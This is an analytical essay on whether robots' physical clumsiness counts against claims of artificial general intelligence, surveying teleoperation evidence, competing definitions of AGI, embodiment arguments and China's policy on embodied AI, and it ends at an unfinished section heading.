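When a robot fails to button a shirt, the cause could be its policy, its fingers or its cameras. If a person can do the task by teleoperation, using the same cameras and grippers, then the hardware is good enough and the problem must be the policy. A person's failure doesn't prove that the hardware is inadequate, because the remote controls may be awkward and a better policy could do the task with the same hardware.

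Robot bodies have long been capable of some housework when a person controls them. In 2008, researchers at Stanford showed a two-armed prototype called PR1 tidying a living room by remote control. No program of the time could have done the same. The training data for every cloned policy are also evidence that the robot's body is capable of the task, because they record a person completing it with that robot or a very similar one.

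Zhao and colleagues' 2023 study of ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot, allows a direct comparison between people and a learned policy using the same arms. The operator moves a second pair of arms, which the robot's arms copy, and feels none of the forces on the robot. After training on 50 demonstrations, the policy put a battery into a remote control in 96 per cent of trials. It threaded a cable tie through the tie's small loop in only 20 per cent of trials. Operators had recorded 100 successful demonstrations of this task, so the arms could do it without a sense of touch.

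Even this comparison is not fully matched, because ALOHA's operators look at the robot directly, which Brooks notes is common in teleoperation, while the learned policy sees through cameras. The cable tie was dark, stood out poorly from its background and took up little of the camera image, so the policy's failures may have been partly due to the cameras. Recorded demonstrations also leave out failed attempts, so they show that a person can succeed but not how often.

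The controls can make a person look clumsy. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate at which the robot followed the operator's movements from 50 times a second to 5, people took 62 per cent longer to thread a cable tie and separate two plastic cups. According to Holson, operators can also do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them, and they usually get no information about forces at the wrist. An operator is therefore in a similar position to the woman with numb fingertips. If the operator succeeds, that is good evidence that the task does not strictly require touch.

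Commercial robots come closer to a matched test, since a remote worker has to rely on the robot's own cameras. When someone takes over Weave's laundry robot to correct a fold, the grippers, cameras and crumpled shirt stay the same, so in these cases the policy was the weak part. This comparison covers only failures that a remote worker could fix, which excludes a jammed motor or a shirt on the floor out of reach.

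In simulation, people and policies can receive exactly the same images. On RoboMME, the memory test, people did much better than the best trained policy, but they used ready-made skills, so their result provides little evidence about hand control. Without those skills, Astra did about as well as the people. Since Astra avoided most of the trained policy's failures, the robot's body and cameras did not cause them, at least on this benchmark.

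Robots can also outperform the people who teach them. Holson wrote that a robot trained on demonstrations can only do as well as its operator, but Generalist reports that GEN-1 learned from its own practice to complete some tasks faster than the demonstrations. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. A robot that outperforms its teacher at one task can still need that person's help with a box of a different shape.

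## Whether definitions of general intelligence include physical skill

A robot that fumbles with plugs is evidence against general intelligence only if general intelligence includes physical skill. Some definitions include it, but under others a machine could qualify without moving anything. People who argue about robots often don't specify which definition they mean, so they can agree on every success rate and still disagree about how close general intelligence is.

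### Goals and learning

A widely cited mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal idea, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) quotes: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

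Here π is the *agent*, any system that receives information and acts on it. An environment μ is whatever the agent acts on, such as a chess game or a kitchen. It returns observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is bounded. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

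Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for a body. They call it "very general in terms of which sensors or actuators the agent might have" (an actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor). A chatbot and a robot arm can both have a score, but nobody can calculate it exactly. The score depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, and no program can work out K for every environment.

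François Chollet, an AI researcher, based his definition on learning instead. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Learning physical skills counts if the tester includes physical tasks in the scope. Chollet's test, ARC, uses puzzles on coloured grids, which don't test physical skill. A roboticist could apply the same definition to leaping between branches, and the squirrels that corrected their aim within five attempts would do very well.

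### Leaving the body out

In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) recommend that definitions of general intelligence focus on "Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks". Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A system reaches their "Competent AGI" level when it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They write that physical ability "increases a system's generality, but should not be considered a necessary prerequisite".

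"Levels of AGI" gives little argument for leaving physical skill out of the requirements for general intelligence. It observes that most definitions already focus on non-physical tasks, and that the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind their other abilities. That lag is a fact about machines rather than intelligence, so it would be a poor reason to narrow the definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for leaving out physical skill. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten areas such as reasoning, memory and vision. It excludes "motor skills or tactile sensing" in order to test the mind itself, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

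The ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human ability tests. That model includes physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one version of the model and counts six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped. Judging by the list, the six are smell, touch, body movement, reaction speed, and the speed and skill of physical actions.

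Other parts of the score include some physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues include reaction times and give one point for moving a pointer quickly and accurately. One of their visual questions asks which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, so a model can get credit for knowing how to close the suitcase but not for closing it. They use a separate term, *Replacement AI*, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

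In March 2026 DeepMind researchers moved partway back towards including physical skill. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. One of them, "generation", is the ability to produce outputs, including motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". They mention touch but leave it out of the detailed list because its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence.

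Motor control is only one part of generation, alongside writing, speaking and operating a computer. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the parts, so a system that writes superbly but has clumsy hands might still outperform the median person. Shane Legg co-authored the 2007 formula, the 2023 levels and the 2026 faculties, which each treat the body differently.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes much further and gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its score for generality:

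G = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system with full marks on everything cognitive and zero on everything physical would score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Adding a single physical area with the same weight as the others would lower its score to 91 per cent, and restoring all six missing abilities would lower it to about 63 per cent. Under the LAPITHS formula, it would score 50 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological model fixes the list of abilities, but whoever adapts it for machines still has to choose the weights.

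### Paid work, coffee and model cars

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Physical work such as plumbing has economic value, so a plain reading of the definition includes it. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. That inference is weaker now that OpenAI has a robotics team again.

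A system might outperform people at "most" work, measured by value, without any physical skill. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts noted that more than a quarter of US economic output comes from industries that depend heavily on physical labour. If the true share of physical work is anywhere near that, other work still accounts for most of the value. Industry figures are only a rough guide, because building firms employ accountants and banks employ cleaners. The blog's author expected capable robots to arrive within a few years of AI that can do most office work, partly because such AI would speed up robotics research, but admitted that this was "handwaving".

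Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a body. A machine has to go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The psychologist Gary Marcus has suggested a harder version, "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", as one of five tests. The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

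The coffee test is an informal challenge without agreed rules about the number of homes, the time limit or the type of coffee machine. These details matter because Figure's robots succeeded at least once in each of 30 rented homes but failed 44 per cent of their trials. Cooking a meal in any kitchen they enter is further off, since robots can't yet reliably clean a kitchen after a meal.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive, and its original form requires physical skill. The system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on academic and programming tests, and assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has no robotic requirement, so a headline about when forecasters expect AGI can be based on either definition. The furniture-building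 robots in Epoch AI's review were still at an early research stage, so assembling the model car may well be the last requirement a system meets.

### A theorem prover that fumbles plugs

An AI system may be able to prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades and still often fail to insert a plug into its socket. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in half its attempts at inserting plugs and similar tasks when it had force readings.

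| Definition or test | Does the plug failure count against the system? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, but by an amount that depends on a technical choice |
| Chollet | Only if the scope includes physical tasks, and less if the system improves quickly with practice |
| OpenAI's charter | Only as a small part of physical work, which may not be needed for "most" |
| Morris and colleagues | It makes the system less general but doesn't stop it being an AGI |
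| Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, within one of the ten faculties |
| LAPITHS | Yes, within the half of the score for sensorimotor ability |
| Coffee test | Yes, if the coffee machine is unplugged |
| Metaculus's model car | Yes, but one successful build is enough |

Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of *reference machine*, the imaginary computer on which the programs run. Simulating an arm, a plug and a socket takes a long program on any ordinary machine, so that environment has a tiny weight and failing in it barely lowers the score. The environment for proving theorems probably has a tiny weight too. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any single environment, somebody can pick a reference machine on which that environment almost entirely determines the score. The theorem prover could therefore rate as brilliant or mediocre,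 depending on whether the machine gives most of the weight to proving theorems or to inserting plugs. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for example to the machine with the fewest internal states.

Even on an ordinary reference machine, the fault that makes the system miss with the plug could lower its score by more than the missed plug alone does. If the system is generally poor at correcting its movements from feedback, it will also do badly in simpler environments, such as one where it must keep a dot on a moving target, and these have much larger weights.

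The Metaculus question has a different weakness as a test of robustness, because a robot could meet its physical requirement with a single filmed success. If the model car needed ten insertions as hard as the plug, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the system would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A team could keep trying until it filmed a success, even if the robot failed 99.9 per cent of the time.

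### The claim that it has already arrived

In February 2026 Nature published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it, along with replies from philosophers. They use a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Chen and his coauthors point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and want to judge machines the same way.

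Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the levels of evidence the four use. One level requires ordinary literacy and conversation. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make, so the four don't think general intelligence requires them. They argue that the best language models already meet the first two levels.

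They also reply to the objection that these models have no bodies. They call it "an anthropocentric bias", meaning that it treats a human feature as essential to intelligence. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only through radio messages. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". Johnson adds their comparison with an octopus, which can control eight arms independently. Nobody thinks human intelligence is less general because people can't do this.

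Two of the replies at Daily Nous respond directly to this passage. Will Conner argues that the demand for a body need not be anthropocentric, since people who make it are often happy to call some molluscs intelligent. They look for the ability to get feedback from an environment and adapt to it. Conner also objects that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative, so he was nothing like a brain in a vat. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) makes a similar point about Hawking and Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author.

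Daniel Story finds it inconsistent that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it biased to include motor control, which humans have. The radio alien might be very intelligent, but if motor control is a core cognitive ability, the alien lacks general intelligence as they define it. They could answer that "almost all" allows for exceptions. That answer works if motor control is one ability among many, but it looks much weaker if every physical chore counts as a separate task.

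The dispute therefore depends on whether controlling a hand is a "cognitive" task. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that the commentary never explains the word. If a cognitive task means a task that requires intelligence, the definition is circular. Feser doesn't discuss bodies, but the complaint applies to them too, because we can't use a circular definition to decide whether inserting a plug is a cognitive task.

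Other critics reject the claim for reasons that would still apply if robots improved. The philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough table of stored replies could produce all the right answers without any intelligence, so it matters how a system produces its behaviour. The same objection would apply to a table of stored hand movements. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because engineers built them to predict text, but have no such explanation of the human mind. This objection would also apply to a robot trained in a known way to copy demonstrations, even if it never failed at a task.

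Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse the four of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on standard tests don't establish. They cite Legg and Hutter in support. Their argument doesn't depend on robots, but brittle robots fit it well. One part of it has become less convincing. They played down AI's solutions to some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of his problems had stayed unsolved because they were obscure rather than deep. That objection doesn't apply to the local smoothing conjecture, which implies two other central conjectures of analysis.

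The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether the dispute is about a single thing. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. For example, once we know what the theorem prover can prove and how often it succeeds in inserting a plug, calling it generally intelligent or not adds no information about either ability.

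### Principled or convenient?

The best-known argument for leaving physical skill out of the definition is that some people can't move their arms or legs and are still plainly intelligent in the general sense. The ability to do physical tasks therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence.

Critics can reply that paralysis usually damages the connection to the body, not the ability to control one. In a 2012 Nature paper, Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman who had been unable to use her limbs for years after a stroke steered a robot arm with signals from her brain and used it to drink coffee from a bottle. The theorem prover already has a working arm and still misses the socket, so its difficulty is unlike Hawking's.

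A stronger version of the argument is about people born with severe muscle weakness who never had the chance to develop skilled hands. They might fumble with plugs when first using a robot arm, and we could infer nothing about their intelligence from this, but we would expect them to improve with practice. This suggests that Chollet was right to focus on learning. A system's failure to improve after long practice would be stronger evidence against its intelligence than clumsy first attempts.

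The argument would also exclude vision and hearing, since blind and deaf people are intelligent too, and most of its supporters don't want that. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points each to vision and hearing, so Helen Keller could not have scored more than 80 out of 100. They can reply that their scale describes the range of a typical educated adult, and that an individual can fall short of it and still be intelligent. That is reasonable, but a typical educated adult also has physical skills, such as inserting a plug, so the reply doesn't justify leaving those skills out.

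Hendrycks and colleagues say they exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than its equipment, a reason that doesn't depend on paralysis. A system shouldn't lose marks for a weak gripper, but controlling the gripper is part of AI, which *AI Evaluation* (2014) notes is about "how the sensors and actuators are controlled, not about their strength". People teleoperating ALOHA's arms threaded cable ties, while the learned policy mostly failed with the same arms. The actuators weren't to blame, so wanting to measure the mind doesn't justify leaving out control.

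The best argument for leaving physical skill out of the definition is that people ordinarily distinguish dexterity from intelligence. They would call a mathematician who can't thread a needle clumsy, but not stupid. Burnell and colleagues also note that producing an output well is at least partly separate from deciding which output to produce. When Astra chose the correct tile but failed to place it, people would usually call only the choice intelligent. This is a good reason to report motor control separately, but it doesn't settle whether a *general* intelligence can do without it.

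The charge that researchers drop physical skill because machines are bad at it doesn't fit Hendrycks and colleagues well. They kept long-term memory storage, worth 10 points, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. Marcus, who proposed the cooking test and rejects the claim that AGI has arrived, is one of their co-authors. Burnell and colleagues added motor control when it was still one of AI's weakest areas.

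The charge that physical skill is excluded to excuse clumsy robots is stronger against the Nature commentary, because its conclusion depends on that exclusion. If ordinary physical chores counted as cognitive tasks, no current model could do almost all cognitive tasks. The commentary's best defence is the example of an alien who talks to us by radio. People would have called such an alien intelligent decades ago, before anyone knew which skills would be hard to build into machines, so that judgement can't be an excuse for today's robots.

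## Arguments from robot performance to general intelligence

People who agree on a definition of general intelligence can still disagree about what it implies when a robot drops a cup or makes a bed neatly. This is because they use different arguments to connect the robot's performance to the definition, four of which are common.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs a body | General intelligence depends on knowledge that only a body can supply. Language models have no body. | Language models can't become generally intelligent. |
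| Brittle robots lack a world model | A system that understood how things behave would cope with small changes. Robots often don't cope. | The systems that control them lack this understanding, which general intelligence requires. |
| Robot progress is a sign | Robotics and language models face the same problems. Robots are improving fast. | General intelligence is near. |
| Robotics is separate | A robot's success depends mostly on its hands, its sensors and its training data. None of these is part of intelligence. | Robot performance is weak evidence either way. |

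Some people accept more than one of these arguments. Several leading Chinese scientists, for example, think both that intelligence needs a body and that work on robots is the way to reach it.

### Does intelligence need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that nobody can reduce everyday human skill to symbols and rules. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, credit him with the point that the physical world contains more information than symbols can convey. Brooks, who now doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, made a similar argument from engineering in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). According to Ma and Narayanan, he held that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world just make the task more manageable.

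Newer versions of the argument are aimed at language models. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a sentence is only one interpretation of a situation. In their example, every explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually comes down to people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm. They add that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, because a planner can't find a feasible route for a robot without knowing how much headroom it needs and how much weight the floor will bear.

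Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a related argument in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). Two people can play a whole board game with pen and paper, but nobody can wash dishes that way. Spiegel concludes that a general intelligence has to solve physical problems such as untying a knot, and that doing so requires understanding more about the world than people can put into words. Spiegel argues that adding images and actions to a language model won't supply this understanding, because developers train separate parts on each kind of data and then join them.

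The best-known evidence that learning requires action is a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, which *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) describes. Held and Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. One kitten moved the carousel by walking, and the other rode along and received the same visual input. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. The experiment supports the claim well for kittens, but neural networks don't have to learn the way kittens do. Astra can guide a gripper to a block, and if OpenAI trained it only on text, images and computer tasks, its training was much like the experience of the kitten that rode along.

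The word "embodied" also covers very different things. Paolo and colleagues count anything that senses its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the result, including a router that adapts to the traffic on a telephone network. Tan and Jaiswal allow a virtual body in a virtual environment. If a router has a body, then a language model that operates a computer and learns from the results could have one too. The thesis rules out language models only if "body" means a physical body, and that version of the thesis has the least support.

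### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan reject the physical version. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and things outside them. They then take five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argue that a system would satisfy all five if it had four properties:

- *Motivation* requires ranking some situations above others. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, but a person can supply it by telling a program which answers are better.
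- *Prediction* doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics.
- *Understanding causes* requires acting and observing what changes. A program can do this with files and websites.
- *Learning from experience* requires feedback. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing, with no physical board.

They conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. To illustrate, they imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells bug fixes and small software tools, compares what each line of work brings in, and drops the one that earns least. A person transfers the money and passes websites' bot checks, but contributes no ideas. The agent depends on a human body, but mostly because banks and websites require one.

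Their answer to Dreyfus is partly mathematical. A signal sampled at more than twice its highest frequency can be reconstructed exactly from the samples, so converting a continuous world into numbers need not lose anything. But this applies only to signals that somebody records, and developers have hardly begun to record touch on a large scale.

In their reply, Ma and Narayanan write that "physical intuition is not necessary for intelligence", because an agent can master a digital environment without it. Spiegel could accept this and still say that such an agent isn't *generally* intelligent, since it fails in a whole class of environments. Their argument works well against the claim that thinking requires a body, but it doesn't address the claim that a system with no physical skill isn't fully general. Whether that claim is true depends on how "general" is defined.

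*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) rates embodiment as more contested than grounding or causal reasoning, but holds that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone can't. The linguists' version of this idea is that people build abstract concepts out of physical ones, as when someone "grasps" an argument. This could be true of people and still do little to rule out general intelligence in AI, because the leading models no longer train on language alone.

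### Do language models with robot arms refute the thesis?

Zhou and colleagues found that Astra, a model that has never had a body, was reliable at simple picking and placing on a physical robot, but not at harder tasks. This is evidence against the view that only a body can supply physical knowledge, because that view implies that such a model should be very bad at controlling a robot.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control of the same two-armed robot. They tested each model on six tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 trials per task and a limit of 40 actions per trial. On most tasks, few trials ended in complete success, but the best models averaged 45 to 48 points out of 100 for partial progress. Leet and colleagues write that the models could usually identify the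 next step and how to recover when an action failed.

A defender of the thesis has two good replies. First, OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra's training included robot data, so Astra may have had a body's experience. Second, everything in its training came from people with bodies, who wrote about cups and filmed themselves pouring tea. But a defender who makes the second reply gives up an important premise. If text and pictures can pass on what people learned through their bodies, a system doesn't need its own body to acquire that knowledge.

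If the thesis is right, we should expect Astra's failures with plugs and other tight fits. However, policies trained on plenty of recorded experience from robot bodies also fail. On the 18 physical tasks in RoboDojo's official test, Zhang and colleagues list success rates of 24.4 per cent for OpenWAM-α and 12.8 per cent for π0.5. Clumsiness at this level therefore can't be unique to minds without bodies.

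These results count against the strong version of the thesis, though how strongly depends on what OpenAI eventually discloses. They don't rule out a weaker version. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body makes physical intuition much easier to learn, and may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expected that artificial intelligence would probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a simulated world rich enough to replace bodies would be so hard to build. That expectation looks doubtful now that language models are producing major mathematical proofs and the best household robots still can't clean a kitchen.

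### Do brittle robots lack a world model?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that machines should learn a world model. Gary Marcus has long argued that language models have no reliable model of this kind. On this view, a robot that reaches for a bottle after someone has removed it doesn't represent the bottle as an object that can be somewhere else.

This argument is separate from the embodiment thesis. Tan and Jaiswal point out that LeCun's work on world models barely mentions bodies. Brooks, who thought intelligence requires a body, argued in 1991 that it doesn't need internal models. Critics of language models who cite both LeCun and Brooks are citing people who disagree about what those models lack.

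Spiegel explains why a network that predicts well might still lack a world model. Training rewards correct predictions, so a network will tend to learn rules of thumb if they are easier to learn than a model of the world and work almost as well. Spiegel's example is a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, which looked like a world model, but later analysis found that it relied on rules such as "if nobody played B4 before A4, then B4 is empty", which aren't true of every game.

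The shortcut experiments on robots fit this explanation well. π0 followed the camera instead of the instruction because both predicted the right movement in its training data. This is the best evidence for the world-model argument because it shows a policy using a rule of thumb where a person would rely on understanding the task.

Other evidence suggests that the latest language models can build a world model when they need one. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned these games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Its score depended on the software used to run it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9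 per cent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. But a game with fixed rules is much closer to Othello than to washing up, so these results don't establish that Astra has a good model of wet plates or crumpled towels.

### Separating ignorance from other causes

A robot with an excellent model of the world can still drop a cup. Its cameras may give the wrong distance, its commands may arrive late, or its fingers may be unable to detect the cup slipping. Before attributing the failure to missing knowledge, researchers have to rule out these causes, usually by fixing one at a time. Some of the experiments in earlier sections do this.

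| Possible cause | How to isolate it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of distance | Supply exact depth | Astra did better on difficult tasks, but still failed about a third of trials |
| No sense of touch | Supply force readings | Astra improved a lot, but still failed half its trials |
| Delay | Keep the simulated world moving while the model computes | Guo and colleagues' model lost roughly a third of its successes |
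| Lopsided training data | Add recordings that break the shortcut | Most of π0's failures on the swapped pairs disappeared |
| Inadequate arms or grippers | Have a person drive the robot | People threaded cable ties that the learned policy usually couldn't |
| Missing knowledge | Ask whether a planned action will fail before the robot tries it | Newer models in Anthropic's tests were better at this than older ones |

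No single cause explains all the failures, and because the tests used different systems, the table can't show how much of a typical failure comes from missing knowledge. The last test is worth using more often, because if a model correctly predicts that a grasp will slip, something other than missing knowledge caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues describe Astra's failures as limits of "physical commonsense", meaning a feel for contact, force and collisions, but caution that their experiments can't separate missing knowledge from poor perception or from the way the model controls the robot. Their harness returned new images only after the arm had moved, so even a model that fully understood how to catch a moving object might have been unable to do it. Delay or the harness could therefore have caused Astra to miss an object on a conveyor belt. They are less likely to explain why it knocked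 over a tower while reaching for a block, because the tower was standing still.

Leet and colleagues' trials come closer to isolating knowledge, because the robot, cameras and instructions stayed the same and only the language model changed. The most useful case is stacking bowls. Every model worked out that the bowls were too wide for the gripper and that it had to pinch the rim. But the rim was so thin that the gripper's position reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing, so the only reliable check was to lift and look. The five stronger models did this consistently and completed the task in at least 70 per cent of their trials. The four weaker ones managed at most 25 per cent, often wasting actions on grasping a bowl they already held.

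The hardware can't explain that gap. The weaker models failed partly because they relied on an uninformative reading, which is an error in understanding. But other models released within the same four months didn't make this error, so it is poor evidence of a limit on what language models can learn.

In another task from the same study, the cause of failure is much harder to identify. The models had to stand bottles upright, and in 180 trials they stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two. The arm had to stretch almost fully to reach the bottles, and the software let the gripper tilt only about 34 degrees in either direction. A clever operator might have dragged the bottles closer first. Without a person attempting the task under the same limits, we can't tell whether the models failed to find a workable method or the set-up made the task nearly impossible.

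Much of the apparent ignorance in these trials is inefficiency. The models generally kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues also describe a study by Jia and colleagues that let Astra write its own control programs. Astra succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight task set-ups on physical arms, though this took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. A critic could answer that needing so many attempts is itself a sign of a poor world model. This is partly fair, since one of the weaker models, Claude Opus 5, took 6.7 actions on average just to position its gripper, and somebody who understood the arm well would need fewer.

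Robots can also be brittle despite having a world model. World action models have one by design, yet FastWAM failed almost completely in randomised scenes after training only on clean ones. A world model can be as narrow as any other learned model, so the argument needs the premise that robots lack a *general* world model. But we would have to test for generality in unfamiliar conditions, and the robot's failure in such conditions was the argument's original evidence.

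### Robots and language models facing the same problems

Some robot developers draw the opposite conclusion from progress in robotics. They point out that software used to operate in a predictable environment, where a copied file arrives intact. Once a program orders taxis or deals with angry customers, it can no longer foresee the results of its actions, and its developers face problems that roboticists know well. Both groups have to store and search enormous recordings, and get a model to recognise when a task is beyond it, predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and learn from experience without a clear score. If the problems are the same, they argue, general intelligence with a body and without one should arrive at about the same time, and rapid progress in robotics would be a sign that both are near.

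The two fields do share these problems, but the problems can be harder in one field than in the other. A language model that overestimates its ability to write a program can run the program, read the error message and quickly try again, whereas a robot that makes a similar mistake with a wine glass may break it on the first attempt. Language models also began with far more training data. So far, the two fields have not advanced at the same pace. Since the argument appeared, in the early years of ChatGPT, language models have proved famous conjectures, while trained robots have become fairly good at folding towels.

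General-purpose models can now control robots themselves, so a different kind of convergence has begun. In Leet and colleagues' tests between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days, the fastest rate of progress through the tasks rose by a factor of 4.4, and the lowest cost per completed step fell by a factor of 6.2. Leet and colleagues connect these gains with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Spiegel thinks people overuse the lesson, since human insight lay behind many of the network designs that made scaling effective.

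The trend is impressive but can't continue in this form, because the score has a maximum of 100. A model at 48 would reach 96 after one more doubling, less than two months later, and growth would then have to stop. The estimated doubling time also depends on a handful of record-setting models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points, and the estimate is about 53 days if that counts as a record and about 42 if it doesn't. The scoring is also generous, because a robot keeps credit for a stage it later undoes. GPT-6 Astra graded the recordings, including those of its own trials.

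If general-purpose models do reach 96, they will have mastered six tabletop tasks that, as far as is known, nobody trained them for. That would be more informative than the same score from a policy trained on those tasks, because it would show that general training can help where it seemed unlikely to. But mathematics, programming and research already provide more direct evidence of how close general intelligence is, and robot control mainly adds breadth to that evidence.

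### China's bet on embodied AI

The Chinese government has given considerable support to the idea that robots are a route to general intelligence. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces official support to May 2023, when the Beijing city government named "embodied intelligence" as one of several new paths to explore. In October 2024 the national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied systems by stage, and the last stage, G5, is AGI. In February 2025 Beijing published a plan to deploy about 10,000 robots by 2027 and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan, or 13.8 billion dollars. The following month, embodied intelligence appeared in the national government's annual work report for the first time.

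Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called embodied AGI "the next step of large language models". The robotics researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He wrote that large models' lack of physical interaction "has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists embodied models as one of three paths to AGI, alongside models trained on big data and copying the brain.

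The fact that so many informed people hold this view is some evidence for it. It would be better evidence if they had reached it independently, but many of them work at institutions the programme funds. The policy also makes sense without the theory, because better robots would help Chinese factories whether or not they lead to general intelligence. So neither the spending nor the number of robots deployed can show that the theory is correct. The grading guide assumes the theory is correct by placing AGI at the top of a scale for robots.

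Hannas and colleagues list several theoretical advantages of embodied AI, including that learning from physical constraints should make a system less prone to *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. So far there is little evidence for this. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, policies trained on robot data reached for a missing bottle, an error that closely resembles hallucination. The sources Hannas and colleagues cite also use "embodied" for simulators and other virtual systems, which makes it harder to say what a success would confirm.

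They think the United States and its allies should take the programme seriously and consider routes to general intelligence other than larger language models. But they add that it is hard to tell how much of this work will speed up AGI and how much will only produce more useful robots, since giving a system a body doesn't automatically make it generally intelligent.

### Is robotics just a separate engineering problem?

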